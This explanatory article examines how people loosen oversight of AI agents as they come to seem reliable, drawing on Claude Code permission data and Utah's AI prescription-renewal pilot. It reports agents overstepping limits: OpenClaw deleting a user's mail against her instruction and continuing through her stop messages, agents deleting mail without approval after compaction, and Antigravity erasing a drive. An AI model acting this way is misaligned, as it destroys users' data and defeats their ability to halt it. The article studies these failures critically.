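# How AI agents are given wider permissions and higher-stakes tasks as they come to seem reliable

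## What does it mean to trust an agent with more?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, moving money or sending an email that a chatbot could only draft. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do, and is usually not the developer of the underlying model. After the agent has worked well for a few weeks, the deployer may stop checking each step, connect it to more accounts, or give it work where a mistake would do more harm. All three are ways of trusting the agent with more, but they go wrong in different ways.

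### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an agent had deleted her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to their mail, calendars and files. It had gained her trust by handling a "toy" inbox of unimportant mail for weeks without trouble, as Landymore reported in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. Then she gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and ended her message with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

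The agent started trashing mail in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded stop command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The command is the word "stop" by itself, and all three of her messages contained other words.

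How much she lost is unclear. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, describes only an attempt to delete mail. The figure of "hundreds of emails" comes from the agent's reply when Yue questioned it afterwards. She posted the reply, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. It is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a fluent admission that isn't based on any log.

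Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the agent's software has a model summarize the session, discards the older text and continues from the summary. Yue said that her real inbox was big enough to trigger this step and that the summary lost her instruction to wait. This is her own explanation, and she had doubts about part of it. When another user suggested that a standing instruction to "be proactive" was to blame, she replied that she had already deleted every such instruction she could find but might have missed one, which was "the part I haven't figured out yet" (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). A later survey, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), presents the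 compaction explanation as established fact. It also places the lost rule in the system prompt, the standing text that opens every session, although Yue had typed hers into the chat.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on her case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an agent to review a mailbox and suggest deletions, but not to act without permission. Once a session passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), they compacted it into a summary, then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule about permission.

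The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions, but 47 of the 75 sessions that lost it still ended without a deletion. The agent also broke the rule in 13 sessions even when the experimenters restated it straight after compaction. In the session they print as an example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which might explain some of these violations. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it cannot establish what happened on her machine.

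The experiment used a single open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a similar loss with frontier models on long programming tasks. The first summary left out about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In records of real users working with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as instructions about what to build. These losses had little visible effect on scores. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted regularly, scores barely changed whether compaction came early or late. A deployer who judged such an agent by its finished work would have had no warning. If Yue is right about the cause, her weeks with the toy inbox gave her no warning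 either, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

### Approval, access and stakes

A permission is what an agent is able and allowed to do without asking a person. Yue's agent was able to delete mail from the start but was not allowed to, and that restriction existed only as a sentence in the chat. A permission prompt is more reliable, at least where the software itself enforces it, because the program halts before the action and waits for a person to approve it, so a bad summary cannot remove the check.

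A deployer can give an agent more freedom from approval, broader access or higher stakes, and can do each of these alone.

An agent has more freedom from approval when more of its actions go ahead without anyone's consent. For example, Anthropic's assistant Claude can write and send email without approval if the user allows it, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. With that setting on, a person no longer reads each draft before it is sent, though the mailbox and the correspondents stay the same.

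Breadth of access is the range of accounts, tools and data the agent can use. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman about an agent that arranged for his dry-cleaning to be picked up. It emailed back and forth with the shop to settle a time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm that someone had collected the clothes, and notified him. The agent had a good deal of access, but if it had failed, he would only have had to take the clothes to the shop himself. He could also have given it the same access and still required his approval for every email.

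Stakes are how much could be lost if a task goes wrong. Yue mostly changed the stakes. She added one more account but used the same tools and instruction as on the toy inbox. This mail mattered, though, and there was far more of it. A task can have high stakes even when the agent's access is narrow. Landymore mentions a researcher in OpenAI's Codex group who claims to have lost $450,000 through an OpenClaw agent with its own X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent gave all its tokens to a stranger who had begged for money in a reply.

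This separation is clearer in theory than in practice, because an agent's access determines how much damage it can do, even on a trivial task. An agent that books dry-cleaning through its owner's email can also forward the owner's other emails if something misleads it. Security engineers guard against this with the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* judges that OpenClaw's permission model violates this principle.

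Access can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure. In one kind, authority that a user granted for a single purpose gradually spreads to other activities. They also observe that the deployer, when configuring the agent, determines how much it does before a human is next involved. The same model can therefore fail differently on the same task in two different setups. Because the incidents come from press reports and similar records, they show which kinds of failure occur but not how common each kind is.

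### Failure rate, severity and irreversibility

The failure rate is the share of tasks or actions that go wrong, and reliability is the share that go right. Both depend heavily on whether you count tasks or actions. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system that is 95% accurate on single steps becomes chaotic over a twenty-step workflow. If errors at each step are independent, the chance of completing all twenty steps without an error is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The same agent then has a failure rate of 5% per action and 64% per task, assuming that one bad step spoils the task.

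An agent's track record is its results so far on the tasks it has been given. Yue's agent had a good track record, but it came from small jobs on mail she could lose without much harm.

Severity is how much harm a failure did, or would have done if nobody had caught it. It differs from stakes, which describe the task before it starts, so a failure on a high-stakes task can still be mild. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, remarks that Yue's inbox may be supremely important only to her, and that health or national defence would be a very different matter. Yue chose the setup and bore the loss herself, but some of the incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected harmed people who had never used the agent.

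An action is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state, or when restoring it would be about as burdensome as the loss. This depends less on the command than on the system around it. Archiving a message destroys nothing. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, a deleted Gmail message stays in the Trash for 30 days, and in an organisation's account an administrator then has 25 more days to restore it before it is gone. The commands in Yue's screenshots referred to trashing mail in a Gmail account, so she could probably have recovered most of it that month, though the journalists who covered the case did not report whether she did. By contrast, in another incident in the collection of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Google's coding agent Antigravity erased an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. It used a command that bypasses the recycle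 bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed.

Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can unsend an email that its recipient has read, or make a leaked document secret again. Other actions can be reversed during a grace period, but only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. A deployer who stops checking what an agent does therefore makes more of its actions irreversible in effect, even if its permissions stay the same.

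### Why oversight loosens

Researchers who study safety have several explanations for why people relax around a system that works.

Risk compensation, also called the Peltzman effect, is taking more risk because a system has become, or seems, safer. The deployer chooses to give up the gain in safety for another benefit, such as speed or more ambitious work, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

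Automation complacency is watching a system less carefully because it usually works. It is an unintended lapse of attention, and a person may keep clicking "approve" long after they have stopped reading. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without real scrutiny. They also describe a Tesla driver who, after months of routine Autopilot use, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a fatal 37-minute trip.

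Normalization of deviance happens when an organisation gradually comes to accept breaking a safety rule because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a company requires two people to sign off every change to the live system its customers depend on. One urgent change goes through with a single signature, then a few more do, and within a year one signature is normal practice, even though the written rule still requires two.

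These explanations predict different evidence. Under risk compensation, the permission settings or the tasks should change, and both changes leave records that someone can count. Complacency may show up only in faster approvals and missed errors, while the settings stay the same. An investigator has to compare an organisation's written rules with its practice to find normalization of deviance.

Yue's account fits risk compensation best. She wrote that she "got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks", and she acted on that confidence by moving to mail that mattered more. Unusually for risk compensation, there was no safety gain to use up, because her estimate of the agent had improved during those weeks but the agent had not. Tom's Hardware attributes the mistake to complacency, which is right in the everyday sense, but she was watching closely enough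 to object while the deletions were still running. Her case is not evidence about organisations, some of which restricted agents instead. Landymore notes that executives at Meta and other companies had banned OpenClaw from work machines.

### Fewer failures, larger losses

One person's lost mail cannot settle whether greater trust in agents does more harm than their growing reliability prevents. That depends on how several quantities move together. Over any period, the total harm from an agent's failures is

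$$H = N \times p \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $p$ the failure rate and $s$ the average severity of a failure.

In an invented example, a company gives an agent 1,000 small tasks a month. The agent fails at 2% of them, and each failure costs $50, so its 20 failures cause $1,000 of harm. When the agent improves and fails at only 0.2% of tasks, the company gives it 5,000 a month, including some where errors are expensive. The average failure now costs $2,000. The number of failures has halved to 10, but the monthly harm has risen to $20,000. If the cost per failure had risen much less, the harm would have fallen. In either case, the extra work may be worth more than the harm it brings.

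The formula averages severity over failures only, so the result can differ from the average stakes of all tasks. Total harm will be lower than an estimate based on average stakes if the agent fails mostly on routine work, and higher if its remaining failures cluster in high-stakes tasks, perhaps because those are longer or less like anything in its track record. Such a cluster won't be visible in the overall failure rate, which may still be excellent.

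So the question about wider permissions is partly about arithmetic and partly about which tasks the errors occur in. If failures become rarer while the stakes rise, what happens to their number, their severity, and the total harm?

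## Do users of coding agents loosen permissions with experience?

Coding agents are a good case for studying changes in permission settings because software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. Anthropic has published detailed usage figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. The company sells Claude Code and has an interest in people leaving it to run, so its interpretation of the figures needs checking.

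### From approving everything to approving nothing

Claude Code reads and edits files on a developer's computer and runs commands in the shell, the text interface that starts programs and manages files. The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, lists six modes:

| Mode | What goes ahead without a person's approval |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as copy, move and delete, inside the working folder |
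| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that a second model passes; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Nearly any action that the second model does not block |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions that the user approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. The mode still shows a few prompts, including one before a command that would delete the user's home folder. According to the December 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can now turn off that prompt too.

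Besides choosing a mode, users can add standing rules. A deny-rule blocks an action in every mode, and an allow-rule lets a kind of command run without a prompt. Users can write allow-rules by hand or create them by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that teams can also store these settings with their shared code. A permission that one developer grants may therefore apply to colleagues who never considered it.

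An allow-rule for any Python command is much broader than one for a single test command. It permits nearly anything, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files or uploads them somewhere.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has comparable settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a security evaluation in which the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran Codex in its Auto-review and Full Access modes and Claude Code in its auto and bypass modes. Anthropic's usage figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't show whether people who use Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot loosen permissions in the same way.

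### The February figures

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions with software that classifies them without letting staff read the contents. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, it compared sessions by how many the user had already run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approve, in which the agent acts without waiting for a person's approval, roughly 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

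Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The researchers also measured how long turns lasted. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced jumps, and suggests that heavy users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious work. But this evidence covers a tiny fraction of turns, and nearly every percentile below the 99th barely moved. Turn length also depends on how fast the model runs and how much work it splits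 among parallel helpers.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is the best evidence that people gave the agent more autonomy because it was performing better, since no other comparison includes a measure of results. But Anthropic's staff are not typical customers, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

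### Is it trust?

Anthropic describes the rise in auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some of it may come from users configuring the product to suit preferences they had all along. Claude Code's default at the time required approval for each action, so new users who wanted looser permissions had to find the setting first. The gradual rise is consistent with this explanation, because an average over many accounts will climb gradually even if each person switches only once, on the day they discover the setting.

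A harder problem is that the users who reach 750 sessions are presumably those for whom the agent worked. The study was published fewer than 153 days after the first eligible users signed up, so anyone who got that far averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. This kind of selection could produce the whole result. In an invented example, a quarter of new users are enthusiasts who auto-approve half their sessions from the start, and everyone else auto-approves a tenth. The average among new users is 20%. If most of the others stop using the agent, so that enthusiasts make up 80% of those who reach 750 sessions, the average in that group is 42%, even though no one's behavior has changed.

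The published curve doesn't show whether people auto-approve more as they gain experience or whether those who auto-approve more are more likely to keep using the tool. Anthropic could test this by following the same accounts over time. If the people who reached 750 sessions had auto-approved only 20% of their first 50, the second explanation would be a poor one.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, offers weak evidence that people stop using Claude Code when things go badly. When a session ran into trouble, users whom a classifier rated as novices abandoned it 19% of the time, against 5–7% for everyone else. The evidence is weak because a novice in that study is someone unfamiliar with the task, who may have used Claude Code for months, and abandoning a session isn't the same as giving up the product.

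The same study shows how much the mix of users and tasks can matter. Each prompt set off about 12 actions in expert sessions and about five in novice sessions, a difference of 140%. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9%, which compounds to about 41%. The February curve plots auto-approval against session count alone, and similar controls could shrink the effect it shows. Time is an obvious confounder because a person who signed up in late September needed months to reach session 750. The sessions of the most experienced users therefore come disproportionately from later dates, when the models and the software were better.

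Users might also turn off permission prompts because they are tired of them, without having formed any view of the agent's reliability. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and warned that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. By August the company put the figure at 97%. That spring, thezvi's newsletter *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* likewise observed that many people had been clicking yes "mostly without thinking".

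A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, though. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a careful reader would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its argument for fatigue rests partly on the fact that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. The option to decline a plan reads "No, keep planning" and invites the user to describe what to change, so many of these rejections may be ordinary revisions, which weakens the comparison.

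The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is harder to interpret than either figure alone. Allow-rules remove prompts for commands that people always approve, so the remaining prompts should be less routine and the approval rate should fall. Better judgement by newer models or less attention from users could explain the rise. The two figures may also cover different groups of people.

Trust and fatigue can work together. Few people would turn off a tedious approval prompt if they expected the agent to wreck their files. In the February data, heavy users ran a larger share of their sessions without approval. The data don't show how much of that difference came from experience, or how much of any effect of experience came from users judging the agent to be reliable.

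### What interruptions can show

Anthropic responds to the worry about lost oversight by arguing that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance and seldom need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong, and Anthropic says their rising interruption rate "indicates some form of active monitoring". In the company's view, good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

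People who interrupt one turn in eleven are watching at least some of the time, but part of the increase in interruptions follows automatically from removing the prompts. In Manual mode, a user who dislikes an action rejects it at the prompt, and Anthropic doesn't count that as an interruption. Without prompts, the only way to object is to stop the turn, so the total number of objections could fall while interruptions rise.

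Longer turns have a similar effect, since each one gives the user more to object to. In the study of 400,000 sessions, turns grew with expertise from five actions to 12. If they grow as much with experience, interruptions at 5% and 9% of turns would mean 1 per 100 actions for new users and 0.75 for experienced ones. This is only an illustration, because expertise and experience are different, but it shows that interruptions can rise per turn while falling per action. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same rise of four percentage points that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

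In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had already received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Such actions may be rare, or people may miss them. We can't tell which from a count of interruptions, because it includes only what somebody noticed. The researchers add that experienced users may simply be doing harder tasks that need more input.

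An interruption may also come too late. Summer Yue objected three times while OpenClaw was deleting her mail, and it kept going. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, says he usually has three or four sessions running in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m., and he could not have interrupted it while asleep.

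Anthropic also interprets opposite trends favourably. It took a fall in interventions by its own staff as a sign that the agent needed less help, and a rise in interruptions by customers as a sign of vigilance. Both interpretations could be right, since the first figure tracks interventions per session over time and the second compares interruptions per turn across levels of experience. But we can't tell from either number whether oversight is adequate without an independent count of the errors that people should have caught.

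### Standing rules and bypassed checks

The August figures describe permissions that the February measure could miss. A session with a broad allow-rule may still prompt the user occasionally, so it doesn't count as full auto-approve, even if the permitted command lets the agent do nearly anything.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand to allow shell commands, according to Anthropic. 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. These two figures add up to 48%, which suggests they are shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that switches off most of the protection. The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of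 users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These numbers are good evidence that loose permissions extend beyond a few heavy users. They are weaker evidence about the effect of experience, because Anthropic didn't break them down by it. The 62% includes anyone who clicked the option once. Allow-rules also persist until someone deletes them, so the share of users who have one can grow even if no one becomes more confident in the agent. But new users start without rules of their own, so a growing user base should have held the share down. Its rapid rise suggests that existing users were adding rules.

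The kind of work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. In the study of 400,000 sessions, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average task, based on what a freelancer would charge for it, rose by 27%. This value doesn't measure stakes, since a cheap change to a live system can do expensive damage. Still, agents were increasingly used for tasks in which their actions took effect directly. The mix of users also changed, so the trend doesn't show that any given person handed over riskier work.

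### The default moves

Until August 2026, new Claude Code users started in a mode that required their approval for every file edit and shell command, and anyone who wanted fewer prompts had to change the setting. Anthropic released auto mode in the week of 23–27 March as a research preview that users had to switch on (*Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026). Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, offered the mode to customers on the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode reached the individual Pro plan in May and three large cloud platforms in June, where users had to opt in. By September the documentation listed isolation as an extra layer of defence for auto mode and no longer as a requirement.

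The programmer Alders (2026) recounts in *Claude Code* that on 1 July Anthropic released a version in which Claude would carry on by itself if the user did not answer its question within 60 seconds. Anthropic made this behaviour optional two version numbers later, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. The same release renamed the mode that asks about each action from "default" to "Manual".

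From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. People who had chosen another mode kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt suggesting they switch. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which the second model blocked more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Sessions for Enterprise and API customers still started in Manual mode.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans the following week. Its *Release notes* for those apps list no such change up to 30 November, so the announcement is the only evidence for that rollout. In Claude Code itself, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting or another exception overrides it. This began with version 2.1.283, which came out by early November. According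 to Anthropic's change log for 4 November, its guided set-up for building new agents now also gives those agents' built-in tools a similar automatic check by default.

Some users may have made auto mode their default by accident. Version 2.1.326, which Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* first recorded on 17 November, fixed a bug that made an extra press of Enter at the end of set-up accept an offer to make auto mode the default. Users can now also loosen permissions when Claude asks to run a shell command, because one of the answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

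Whether auto mode is a looser setting depends on what it replaces. It removes users who read every prompt in Manual from most decisions, but it adds a check by the second model for users who bypassed all checks. It also suspends allow-rules broad enough to let commands skip that model. With a quarter of sessions starting in bypass mode, the move may have tightened control for many users. But auto mode, the new default, also weakens another check by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In the February study, Claude asked such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users stopped it.

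The change in default also affects what can be learned from later usage figures. Vorwerck reports on Anthropic's site that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Longer runs would be expected once the vendor removed most of the prompts, whatever users thought of the agent. People who joined after 14 August gave up approval of individual actions in one of their first sessions, before they had any track record by which to judge the agent.

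These newer users go back to Manual or another restrictive mode only by deliberate choice. Vorwerck's interviewees, whom Anthropic selected as satisfied customers, do this for particular kinds of work. Zhou goes back to approving actions when Claude reviews another team's code for him. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each of the agent's actions by hand. He weighs the time he would save against what the agent might get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".

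## What are agents now trusted to do in finance, medicine and infrastructure, and on what record?

Chad Kunsman can largely decide for himself how closely to watch an agent on his company's servers. But when an agent renews a prescription, its mistake may harm a patient who never chose its settings, and the law also governs what it may do. Utah has let a company try this and has published the contract, which shows what the agent may do alone and what evidence the state asked for first.

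### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs an online AI system that asks people about their health and gives them medical information. In Utah, the system also handles requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to do this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

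The waiver came from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a limited time so that the state can learn from a trial. The office and the company signed their contract in October 2025, although it appears online as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Patients keep their right to sue, but for the contract's 12-month term the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for authorising renewals, or against clinicians whose names appear on renewals for patients they have never dealt with.

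A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and passes the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers complicated or doubtful cases to a doctor, and it is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

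The contract reduces the doctors' part in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In Phase Three, then, at least nine in ten renewals would be issued without a doctor looking at them. The pharmacist can still see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, and the state can end the pilot at any time.

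For the first phase, the contract counts 250 patients across all drugs, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from *JAMA Health Forum*. Press reports described the phase differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which cites Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system would handle that class alone. The difference is large because the contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so under the reported rule doctors would have to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Under the contract, 250 patients are spread across 192 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug, though some patients renew several.

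Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, but the approved list includes ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen and celecoxib. The contract excludes controlled substances, the legal category that covers opioids and most stimulants. Doctronic also left out all injectables, its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare for *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

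The medications remaining on the list vary widely in how much harm a mistake could do. The list includes vitamin C and stool softeners, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic suggests that routine renewals count as a "lower risk patient encounter". That is plausible for a patient who has taken the same tablet for years without trouble, but a renewal is also a chance to notice that something has changed. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News for *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a clinician who hears about a headache or a rash has to judge whether the drug caused it.

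### The record before the pilot

When Doctronic applied, its record was in a different job. Its proposal cites a study that compared the system with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Utah officials said this analysis helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026).

Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases, so many consultations had plans that counted as matching although the diagnoses differed. This may be reasonable, since two different minor infections can both be treated with rest and fluids, but it means the 99.2% agreement on plans was easier to reach than it sounds. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the system's performance superior in 36.1% of cases.

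Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints. Someone renewing a heart drug already has a diagnosis, and the system has to find out whether anything has happened since then that makes the drug unsafe. A good score in urgent care is some evidence of general medical competence, but the study did not measure how often the system misses something that makes a renewal unsafe. The company also cited more than 14 million chats since 2023. These are evidence of heavy use, but the proposal gives no error rate for them.

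Phase One exists because the state did not consider this evidence enough to remove doctors at once. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, was less cautious. Before the pilot had any published results, he told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

### What has happened since

The pilot went live in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review, or in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state announced it on 6 January. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. A doctor had to approve every renewal, although several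 news reports said that the system was already renewing prescriptions without one. This requirement was still in place seven months in, when Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work".

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board wanted the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. It also complained that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made.

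The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) answered that a doctor was reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer to the objection that the system was unsafe in April, but not to doubts about the safety of later phases. The state promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" in Phase One before Phase Two could begin. The contract names the measures for this, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no threshold for any of them.

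About three months in, the office reported on its status page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its doctors disagreed with the system and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses. The office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely, but did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

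Results from the first five months came out in May. For every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal in 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The first doctor agreed with about 65 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six or seven. Doctors thought about nine of the 28 requests passed to them did not need to be.

A second doctor then reviewed the recommendations that the first had not accepted, and agreed with the system on most of them. Counting a recommendation as right if either doctor accepted it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for a later meeting with the medical board, presents this favourably, saying that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The second review shows that the 9% were not all errors. But it could only raise the agreement rate,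 because the second doctor did not check the renewals that the first had approved for mistakes.

The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. The pilot's slow pace also suggests a small sample. Doctronic told the state that it served tens of thousands of people a day, but after seven months the pilot was still in a phase meant for 250 patients. Either few people in Utah had used it, or the state wanted more evidence before continuing.

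During these months the state tightened the pilot's terms. Its slides describe outside validation of the company's data, clearer liability terms, stronger requirements for health records and continuity of care, and the removal of one drug from the pilot's list. Health records had been a particular concern, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the records held by a patient's usual doctor. Without them the system relies mainly on pharmacy data and what the patient reports, and can't check whether a kidney test the patient remembers as fine was actually fine.

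The state also set up a joint working group with the medical board and an advisory group of clinicians and researchers. One of its members is Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who had criticised the pilot. She had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system substantially after adoption and nobody examines the change as closely as the original.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found so many of its referrals overcautious. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but the 91% might not apply to a system that approves more readily. The policy office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it.

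The 12-month contract ended in late October 2026 and allows one extension of up to a year. Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension or a move to Phase Two. Utah has approved a plan for an AI system to renew prescriptions by itself, but as far as the public record shows, the system has not yet done so.

### More companies and new tasks

Utah approved three more pilots before the first had reached its autonomous phase. It announced them on 5 October 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises them. None of the three had started by early October, according to *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*, a French report on the programme, and each company needs written permission before it moves to a phase with less oversight.

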